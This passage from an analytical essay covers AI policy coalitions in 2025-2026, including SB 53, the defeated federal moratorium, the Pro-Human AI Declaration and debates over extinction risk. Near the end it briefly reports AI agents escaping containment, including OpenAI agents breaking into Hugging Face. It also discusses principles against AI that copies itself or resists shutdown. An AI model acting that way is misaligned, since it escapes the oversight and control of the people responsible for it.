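| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

SB 53 also kept protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. It applies to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company with revenue of at least $500 million. Wiener had first proposed a maximum of $10 million and audits starting in 2030, but dropped both to reduce opposition.

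The weaker bill met less resistance. The state senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before Newsom signed. Afterward Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still wanted changes.

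The registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute, child-safety groups, the California branch of the AFL-CIO (the state's main labor federation), the service workers' union SEIU and a council of iron workers. The building trades, which include iron workers, have resisted limits on data centers, but a rule about publishing safety plans doesn't take away any of their construction work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was not on the list, but it belongs to the AFL-CIO, and its absence does not mean it opposed the bill.

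Celebrity support was therefore not enough to pass a strong bill, and a weak one passed without it. The 2024 campaign may still have helped indirectly, because Newsom appointed the experts in response to the argument over SB 1047.

In early 2026 PauseAI demanded that California's attorney general investigate whether OpenAI had released a coding model without meeting the safety standards it had published under SB 53. Holly Elmore, who runs the American group, thought the company was "just testing the law", according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). A developer can hardly call standards it wrote itself unreasonable, so SB 53 would have very little effect if the state failed to enforce even those standards.

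### What the 2025 moratorium threatened

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would bar state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. This is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws or forbids states to make them. Supporters said companies could not work with 50 different sets of rules.

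Performers and musicians stood to lose likeness laws they had recently won. The best known was Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) Act, which protects people against AI imitations of their voices. Composers asked their colleagues to lobby senators to defend it, and the Dramatists Guild passed the appeal on to playwrights. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) added that artists would lose state rules requiring companies to disclose their training data, and that without those disclosures they could hardly prove that anyone had copied their work.

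In a joint letter, the AFL-CIO and 32 other labor organizations listed the dangers of AI trade by trade (AFL-CIO, 2025). Nurses worried about secret algorithms that assigned patients, warehouse workers about surveillance, transport workers about vehicles with no human in charge, and writers and performers about theft. The electricians' and nurses' unions both signed, although they have taken opposite sides over data centers. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on social media and chatbots.

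Catastrophic-risk advocates had hardly any laws to defend. SB 53 was still a bill, as was New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure that passed the state's legislature in June. The moratorium would have blocked both for a decade, and many of these advocates expected superintelligence sooner than that. Unlike artists, who stood to lose rights they already had, safety groups stood to lose the chance of new laws from the only legislatures that seemed willing to act.

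### How the alliance came together

The opponents of the moratorium campaigned without a common statement. The artists wrote to the Senate's leaders in May, and the unions wrote to senators in June. Five performing-arts and professional labor organizations, including SAG-AFTRA and the musicians' union, signed both letters. In another letter, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, asked Congress to drop the clause. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected objections under the title *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, then published ten more.

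Supporters of the moratorium tried to split this opposition. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried that the moratorium would override her state's ELVIS Act. At the end of June she and Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the moratorium, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and people's likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

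EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out that under that condition, the more precisely lawmakers had aimed a law at AI, the more likely the moratorium was to block it. An ordinary fraud law would probably survive because it affects people and machines alike, but the ELVIS Act was more at risk because it responds to AI imitation in particular, so its burden falls mainly on AI. A court might have read the condition more generously, but musicians would have had to go to court to find out.

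Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety among other issues, made the same objection and defended the ELVIS Act, a law for singers, by name, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Writers Guild of America East told people to call their senators. In its *Legislative Alert*, the AFL-CIO argued that the compromise was in one way worse than the original, because states could not enforce even long-standing common law against AI.

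Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined the Democrats in moving to strike the whole clause. The Senate struck it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. That margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the clause, because even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Artists and safety groups were only part of the opposition. Republican state politicians defending their own powers may have influenced Republican senators more than anyone in Hollywood did.

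### Why defending laws is easier than writing one

The moratorium was the kind of shared threat that brought different movements together in Van Dyke's research. Each group only had to prefer its own state laws to having none, so singers and safety researchers could both oppose the moratorium without taking a position on each other's issues, such as who owns a voice or the risk of bioweapons.

The state lawmakers and the Human Artistry Campaign could work together without agreeing on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, another question that Sabatier counts among core beliefs. The lawmakers wanted to keep their own authority. The Human Artistry Campaign accepted that many areas need federal action and objected mainly that Congress was removing state laws without first providing any federal protection.

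A new law requires much more agreement, since its supporters have to settle whom it covers, what those companies must do and who will enforce it. Each decision creates opponents and may drive away supporters. Artists could endorse SB 1047 fairly easily because Wiener and the bill's sponsors had already made these decisions, so the artists did not have to write the bill with them. The groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 attempted something closer to joint drafting.

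Procedure also helped the moratorium's opponents, who needed only a Senate majority to delete one clause. SB 1047's supporters had to get the bill past two houses and a governor, any of which could stop it.

### Preemption returns in pieces

The campaign for preemption continued after the vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome.

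On March 20, 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and asked Congress to turn it into law. Like the 2025 moratorium, the framework would override state AI laws, but it offered more in return. The right-hand column of the table draws on TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* and on Andrew Ng's description in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*.

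| Group | At risk in the 2025 moratorium | In the March 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Performers and musicians | Likeness laws such as the ELVIS Act | A federal law against the abuse of digital replicas |
| Copyright owners | State rules on disclosing training data | Courts decide whether training is lawful, with no new legislation |
| Child-safety groups | State laws on chatbots and social media | Federal child-safety rules |
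| Unions | State limits on surveillance and automated firing | A statement that workers must share in AI's benefits |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then still bills | Federal rules override state limits on AI development |

Ng, who supports the framework, adds that states would keep control of zoning, so towns could presumably still refuse data centers. States could also enforce general consumer laws and decide how their own agencies use AI. But they would lose the power to limit AI development, which catastrophic-risk advocates most want them to use. SB 53, by then in force, would be an obvious target.

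SAG-AFTRA, which had signed two letters against the moratorium, welcomed the framework. TheWrap's headline overstated the union's position, because the words "strongly support" in the union's statement referred to the proposed law on digital replicas. In the passages TheWrap quoted, the union took no position on overriding state laws. It agreed that courts should settle disputes over AI training and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas.

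The union's position was consistent with 2025, when artists had objected to preemption without federal protection. The White House was now offering some. But an alliance whose members each joined to protect something of their own can break up if the other side makes each a separate offer. Blackburn and Cruz had tried this hastily, and few of the people their exemption was meant to help trusted it. A federal replica law would be a much better offer. If Congress tied one to a ban on state safety laws, actors would have to decide whether to accept the loss of SB 53 in exchange.

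## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

The groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium wrote separate letters and never had to agree on AI policy. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, tried to unite a similar range of groups behind common principles. It brought about 90 political, labor, religious and community figures to a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in.

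Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had sent the invitations. The institute's page for the meeting lists staff from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, along with a policy manager from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the head of PauseAI's American branch. It also lists Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, but nobody who worked for SAG-AFTRA.

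The institute deliberately left out the AI companies. In 2017 it had published 23 principles for AI research with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that she had seen the companies' interests dominate other events because of their size and money, and that the institute wanted to avoid that this time. The companies' absence also made it easier for the other participants to agree on whom to blame.

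At least 94% of attendees approved every position in the final text. This is less surprising given that the institute had chosen the guests and held earlier workshops to draft the text. Still, the guests included both Sanders and Trump supporters, who could easily have failed to agree.

### What each group got

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of childhood and human relationships, individual liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Some news reports, including one in Dawn, counted 34, possibly because a draft on the institute's website prints one principle twice.

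| Group | What the Declaration offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Artists and performers | Labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work | Permission and payment for training, consent to digital replicas |
| Workers | Broadly shared prosperity, and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work | Bargaining rights, limits on layoffs and workplace surveillance |
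| Parents | Tests of chatbots for suicide risk before release, and a ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment | Age limits |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | A conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches, and independent review before development of some systems | A pause on today's most powerful models, limits on computing power |
| Neighbors of data centers | Nothing specific | Power bills, water, noise and a local veto |

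Parents and catastrophic-risk advocates got the most specific promises. The Declaration compares chatbots to drugs and names harms that companies should test for, including increased suicidal thoughts. The principles for workers are so much vaguer that an employer could lay off half its staff and still claim to support shared prosperity.

Artists got less from the Declaration than any other group that signed it. It does not mention copyright. Its principle on data rights would let people delete their personal data from AI training sets. An actor might argue that this covers her voice, but a novelist would have trouble arguing that a published novel is personal data.

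The clause on superintelligence closely follows the institute's statement of October 2025. It calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". People who hope for superintelligence in ten years and people who hope never to see it can both sign this. The clause does not define superintelligence or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

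Another principle, which has attracted less attention, is that companies must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction. It is stricter than the clause on superintelligence because it sets no condition for lifting the ban.

### Who signed and who did not

SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, PauseAI and ControlAI signed the Declaration as organizations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also signed. The Future of Life Institute lists the individual endorsers on the Declaration's website, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu. SAG-AFTRA's general counsel and several members of its boards also signed individually.

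The most active creative and labor organizations are mostly missing from the list of signatories. The Writers Guild, the Authors Guild, the American Federation of Musicians and the Human Artistry Campaign are not on it. Nguyen's article names a "Screen Writers Guild" as a signatory, but no such body is listed. The Teamsters, the dockworkers, the building trades and the AFL-CIO itself are also absent. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute is a separate entity, and the Future of Life Institute had to correct an early announcement that confused the two.

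An organization may be missing from the list of signatories because nobody asked it to sign, or because its board was busy with other matters. Signing also commits signatories to little, since they agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The length of the list is a poor measure of support, because it includes a travel website and a German network for research into extraterrestrial intelligence.

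The Project Liberty Institute, a signatory that is part of a group of organizations founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, wrote that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Most signatories added no comment, so it is unclear how many of the 33 principles each would lobby for.

### Joining grievances or listing them

The term "pro-human" is hard to oppose, and the Declaration's preamble adds someone to blame by accusing companies of a "race to replace" people. According to the preamble, AI first replaces people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and later in most jobs and decision-making roles. This is frame bridging, because it gives separate grievances a common cause. An actor who loses a part to a synthetic performer and an activist who fears that humanity will lose control can blame the same companies for different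 stages of the same process.

However, only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble. The other signatories endorsed the list of principles. To see whether the list connects their grievances, we can ask whether any single principle gives two groups something they each want.

Several of the declaration's provisions appeal to people with different concerns about AI. One calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. A mother who has lost a son and a campaigner who fears extinction can both support it without agreeing on which danger is worse. Independent safety standards have a similarly broad appeal, since a regulator with the power to test chatbots for suicide risk could also test them for help with biological weapons. Labels on AI-generated content serve actors who compete with it and parents who don't want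 a chatbot to pass itself off as a child's friend.

This explanation fits training data less well, because a company can pay for novels and still replace novelists. Copyright could also have split the signatories. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed work, endorsed the Declaration. So did Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons, which helped AI-using artists write to Congress in 2023. A principle requiring licenses would probably have pleased Newton-Rex but troubled Lessig.

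The campaigning group Ekō, which says it has 23 million members worldwide, added creative work to the argument when it invited the public to sign. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that AI "was built on our collective human knowledge and creativity" and mentions rising energy bills. Another version of the petition, Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration*, concludes that AI "belongs to all of us" and sets a goal of one million signatures. The idea of shared ownership may appeal to readers, but it is awkward for a novelist, whose claim to payment depends on owning her book.

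The Declaration therefore does best at uniting parents with catastrophic-risk advocates. It includes workers in its narrative but makes no specific demand for them, and it mostly omits the artists' fight over training data.

### The institute's poll

On February 19 and 20, between the meeting and the publication, the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely American voters about the declaration's principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, including 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules.

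The question made the choice easy. The first option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy and accountable companies, and listed no drawbacks. The second included avoiding heavy rules and letting markets decide. Someone who wanted both fast progress and protection for children had to give up one of them.

The question about superintelligence is more informative because it concerned a specific policy. Of those polled, 69% agreed with the Declaration's conditional ban and 9% disagreed. The 69% agreement is much higher than the 48% who favored an outright pause in Politico's September poll, perhaps because "until it is safe" sounds more reasonable than "stop". The margin of error, 4.7 percentage points, is unusually large for the sample size. Weighting the answers to match the electorate left the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

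The poll did not measure how much AI mattered to voters relative to other issues, so a voter could agree with all 33 principles and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

### From New Orleans to Washington

The institute had more money to spend on the cause than most of its new allies. Its press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute had more than 35 full-time staff, including one who worked with labor unions and another with religious groups. As a charity, it could not endorse candidates in the midterms.

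Some of the signatories also lobbied together. In May, staff from the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the Alliance for Secure AI joined Bannon in signing an open letter to President Trump, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They asked him to require safety tests of the most powerful models before release, a narrower request than the Declaration's. The letter's signatories were mostly conservatives whom Trump might listen to.

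The alliance made its largest public appearance on September 15, at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speakers included Coxon and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned her compromise on the 2025 moratorium, also attended.

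Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked the power of the technology industry, but they disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act alone. Sanders and Bannon were not offering a joint plan, although a government could use access to chips as leverage for a treaty. They disagreed even about who should have authority over AI, which is a core belief in Sabatier's terms.

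Two other speakers made demands that did not require a ban on superintelligence. Garcia told Curi (2026), in a *Scoop* interview before the event, that she wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training.

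The same day, the Pro-Human AI Coalition launched with more than 50 member organizations. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, research, investment, philanthropy and "movement-building". The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Quebec AI institute Mila, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and a group called Ergo Impact. Labor leaders and actors had spoken from the stage, but funders and researchers were in charge of the coalition, and its steering committee included no union or artists' organization.

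### Humans First

Another signatory, Humans First, shows how hard it is to unite left and right in a single organization. Joe Allen, a writer for Bannon's *War Room* program, had used the phrase "humans first" since 2025 to describe his opposition to "transhumanism", the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. He did not believe AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought the warnings could be the basis of a social movement. That summer he began discussing one with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

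In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. The center incubated the group and lent it startup money. Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, an early organizer of the conservative Tea Party movement, led its right wing. Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack.

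About 75 people discussed AI with speakers from the group at a meeting in a Manhattan church that month. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that the audience included neighbors worried about their electricity bills as well as AI engineers. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse donations from large AI companies and their investors.

The experiment ended in April, when Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as chair and the left wing began setting up separately. "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris," Kremer told Transformer. She thought neither side's supporters would trust a group tied to the other. Allen, who had wanted a movement without a party, left.

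Kremer's explanation is a good argument for coalitions of separate organizations. The AFT and Humans First can both sign a declaration because they don't have to share a chair, a mailing list or a candidate. Attacks from the right probably also hastened the split by making an alliance with progressives a liability for anyone who wanted Trump's attention.

The group then turned to data centers. It called a national day of protest in July and planned a bus tour in September, which had 35 stops according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). Local opponents already had a grievance, so Humans First could offer them publicity and a shared protest date without first persuading them that AI was dangerous.

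### The charge of manufactured opposition

Conservative critics call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests that pretends to come from ordinary people. Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that the Center for AI Safety had built the group to sell regulation to conservatives. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, shared the article in a post viewed more than 21 million times, and Musk called it "troubling".

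Much of the story about the group's origin is true. Staff of the center incorporated Humans First, and in July Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how large it was. Jeremy Ornstein, who opened the Manhattan meeting for Humans First, had attended the New Orleans meeting as a member of the center's staff. The center's money also came partly from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Between late 2022 and early 2024, the center received more than $10.5 million from the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too.

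Kremer's denial only partly answers this. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and that Humans First had taken nothing from him. But an unpaid loan from an organization he once funded is still a real, if indirect, connection. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by the effective altruism movement over six years. This is weaker evidence, because the total covers many political causes and grants and so shows very little about who pays for campaigns against AI.

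Some critics have interests of their own, since Musk runs an AI company and Sacks is a venture capitalist. The alliance also has critics on the far left. The World Socialist Web Site accuses Sanders and the union leaders of legitimizing the far right at an event organized by a group funded by billionaires.

Andrew Ng objects more to the messages than to the money. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, which does not mention the Declaration, he proposes asking whether campaigners hold a consistent position or just promote whatever will sway the public at the moment. Some signatories do use research to choose their words. The Seismic Foundation, whose staff helped run the American message test, signed the Declaration. One of the new coalition's projects is to develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action". One of the New Orleans guests, a manager of an AI safety media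 fund at the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company HitRecord, described his job as getting popular social media creators to spread "research backed messages". Viewers may not know that a safety campaign helped shape the creators' videos.

Ng's test gives a mixed result. The Declaration never uses the word "extinction", as one would expect from people who had read the polls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the public's new anger at AI companies had given safety advocates an opportunity. But a text written only to please the public would have promised more about jobs, which did best in the American test, and might have dropped superintelligence. The institute kept its main demand, the ban it had called for in October 2025, and mostly changed the argument around it. It polled the principles only after the New Orleans meeting.

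The allies mainly reply that they have their own members and their own reasons. Weingarten told Nguyen that the AFT had already written "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools and that the two organizations had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. She joined because a teachers' union alone can put only so much pressure on lawmakers, while one allied with churches and conservatives might make them nervous. SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike over AI almost three years before the Declaration. Both unions can pay for their campaigns with members' dues, so they would presumably still campaign on AI if every safety foundation closed.

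Outside money doesn't make a grievance false, and in McCarthy and Zald's theory outside funding is ordinary for a movement. The important questions are whether people would hold the same view without the funding and whether they know who is paying.

The protesters in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July seemed to hold the view already. More than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain against a data center that CoreWeave was building. Their politics varied, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who had helped organize the protest with the group, learned about Kremer's role in January 6 from a reporter that day. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said. Humans First could answer part of the charge against it by publishing the size of its loan and the names of its donors, so that local organizers like her could decide whether they wanted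 its help.

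## Disagreements between creative workers and catastrophic-risk advocates

In September 2026, with Jacob Coxon's resignation still in the news, The Verge asked Hollywood companies and unions about warnings that AI could cause human extinction. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East, which represents screenwriters in the eastern half of the country, replied, but Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and other companies that use AI did not. According to the extract in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026), The Verge reported that entertainment unions were "urging the public to stay focused on what's already happening".

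The Verge treated the two subjects separately because the AI tools that studios use are not the systems that alarmed Coxon and Evan Hubinger. It said the studio tools seem less dangerous to human survival but do threaten some people's jobs. Union rules haven't kept AI out of film and television, but they give workers a way to fight back when it harms them.

Someone can share the unions' priorities and still fully believe Coxon's warning. SAG-AFTRA itself had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a conditional ban on superintelligence. But a union works for its members, and SAG-AFTRA has nobody to bargain with over superintelligence, whereas it can enforce a contract clause on digital replicas this year.

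On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain published a speech by the screenwriter Jack Thorne, which Woodley (2026) presents in *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*. In enclosure, English landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. In the comparison, AI companies are the landowners and writers are the villagers. The headline is a call for writers to fight the destruction of their profession. This is a clear injustice frame, and people can accept it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

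### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made an influential version of this argument in the science magazine Undark in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. He thought most of the signatories he knew were sincere, but he argued that the warning suited their industry because talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company less than fixing biased systems or dealing with lost jobs and rising energy use. He expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. He also called doomsaying "great marketing" because it makes the product sound too powerful for any business to ignore.

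Calo allowed that society could in theory deal with both kinds of harm, but money and attention are finite. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that rules written with superintelligence in mind can interfere with other rules. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue system but make AI companies harder to inspect and monopolies harder to break.

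Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter but object to the arithmetic behind some of the warnings. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, they argue that if we count everyone who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice. They conclude that people who reason this way can never treat a present harm as comparably important, so real dialogue with them is impossible.

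The fullest reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they have a side in the dispute, but they break the argument into claims that anyone can check. They ask whether talk of extinction has really had four effects that critics blame on it:

- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply.
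- Policy debates dominated by technology executives. Executives already had power and money, and in the tobacco and energy industries they usually played down risks.
- Companies that steer discussion toward the future. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks, which is an odd way to advertise them.
- Politicians who neglect present harms. Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes.

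Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms, though they concede that some tradeoffs exist. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. They hold critics to a high standard, asking for proof that the warnings caused each effect, and they wrote before September 2026, when the warnings came to dominate the news. But their example of Newsom is a good one, and it could also support the reverse claim. If some of SB 1047's celebrity supporters were right about why he signed the actors' replica bills, a present harm distracted from a future one.

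Experiments have found that warnings of catastrophe don't make people worry less about present harms. The argument that these warnings are a distraction therefore applies only to legislators' time and donors' money.

The charge that warnings of catastrophe are advertising for AI is weaker than it was in 2023. Calo expected companies to face few demands, but SB 1047 would have required much more of them than he foresaw, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. His expectation fits SB 53, the weaker law that followed, better.

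In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon insisted that the danger "is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone down their fears for the press. The science writer Philip Ball was not persuaded, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take a more careful position in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, writing that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

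AlgorithmWatch's objection to counting future generations is reasonable, but the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't rely on them. About eight billion people are alive now, and a 1% chance of losing all of them is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths. That argument depends on whether the 1% is believable. Loi and colleagues doubt that too, because such estimates are personal judgments rather than observed frequencies, like those for coin flips.

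Creative workers and catastrophic-risk advocates are unlikely to compromise on how serious each harm is, which is a core belief in Sabatier's terms, but they can compromise on practical measures. A Senate committee can hear from an actor and a safety researcher on the same day, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence can also fund research on automated firing.

### How powerful will AI become?

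In October, Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all. The day before, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026) reported that the actor and director considered such talk propaganda. Affleck knows the technology better than most actors, since he had sold an AI startup to Netflix for $587 million earlier in the year. The sale also gives him a reason to want others in Hollywood to feel relaxed about AI.

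Affleck dismissed fears about jobs along with fears about extinction. Many creative workers separate the two and accept only the first.

Richards and colleagues give the most detailed reasons for doubting the second. An AI that wanted to do without people would first need mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories that ran without them. Until then, killing us would cut off its own supplies, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive. Robots are also improving more slowly than software. Fully automating the economy would take a long time, and people could notice the danger and stop at each major step, which Richards and colleagues call a checkpoint.

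Richards and colleagues assume that a dangerous AI would understand its own interests and that people would act in time. Their argument also deals mainly with rogue AI. Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to extinction, in which someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, which would not require automated mines. Richards and colleagues concede that people could kill enormous numbers of people by misusing much less capable systems.

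Some of the early skepticism about catastrophic risk is harder to defend now that AI systems have escaped containment. In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Barmack (2026), in *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?*, reports that agents also got out of supposedly closed environments at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and the financial damage was minimal, so it is a long way from extinction.

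On the labor left, journalist Garrison Lovely's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026) challenges the idea that AI is overrated. It cites an analysis of payroll data by Stanford economists, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year.

That large drop doesn't show how good AI is at the work. Employers might stop hiring young programmers because they expect AI to replace them, and then find that it can't. So a worker can think, without contradiction, that AI is overrated and that it threatens her job. A catastrophic-risk advocate's prediction, on the other hand, comes true only if AI becomes extremely capable.

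Another core disagreement is over how capable AI will become, which directly affects how serious the problem is. This is a disagreement about facts. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading researchers, assess the danger so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. Further evidence could change people's minds about this more easily than about whether a novelist should own her style.

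Meanwhile, allies can agree on rules that take effect only if the danger appears. For example, a law could forbid the release of any model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. If the skeptics are right that no such model is coming, developers would pay for little more than the test. The checkpoints argument even supports such a law, because checkpoints only work if somebody is watching them.

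### Would payment or a halt solve both problems?

Most creative organizations want AI development to continue, but on better terms. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA argued in the World Economic Forum's *AI and Hollywood* (2024) that the use of AI must be "human-centred in every industry". The producer Kathleen Kennedy quietly brought together a group of Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technology people, who published a framework in favor of human-controlled AI in August 2026. Rushfield (2026), who took part, describes it in *First Look*.

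The film producer Cary Woods (2026) is more enthusiastic about AI. In *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, he accepts that artists have legitimate concerns about ownership, pay and consent, but thinks rejecting AI outright would be a mistake because it could help films get made that would otherwise never reach the screen. His examples include Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon's last interview, which combines AI-generated video with archival material.

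Unions object more strongly to training AI on creative work. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' union and both Writers Guilds filed a joint brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Phillips (2026), in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*, quotes their complaint that the company is "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people". They want the judge to rule that training on such work is not fair use.

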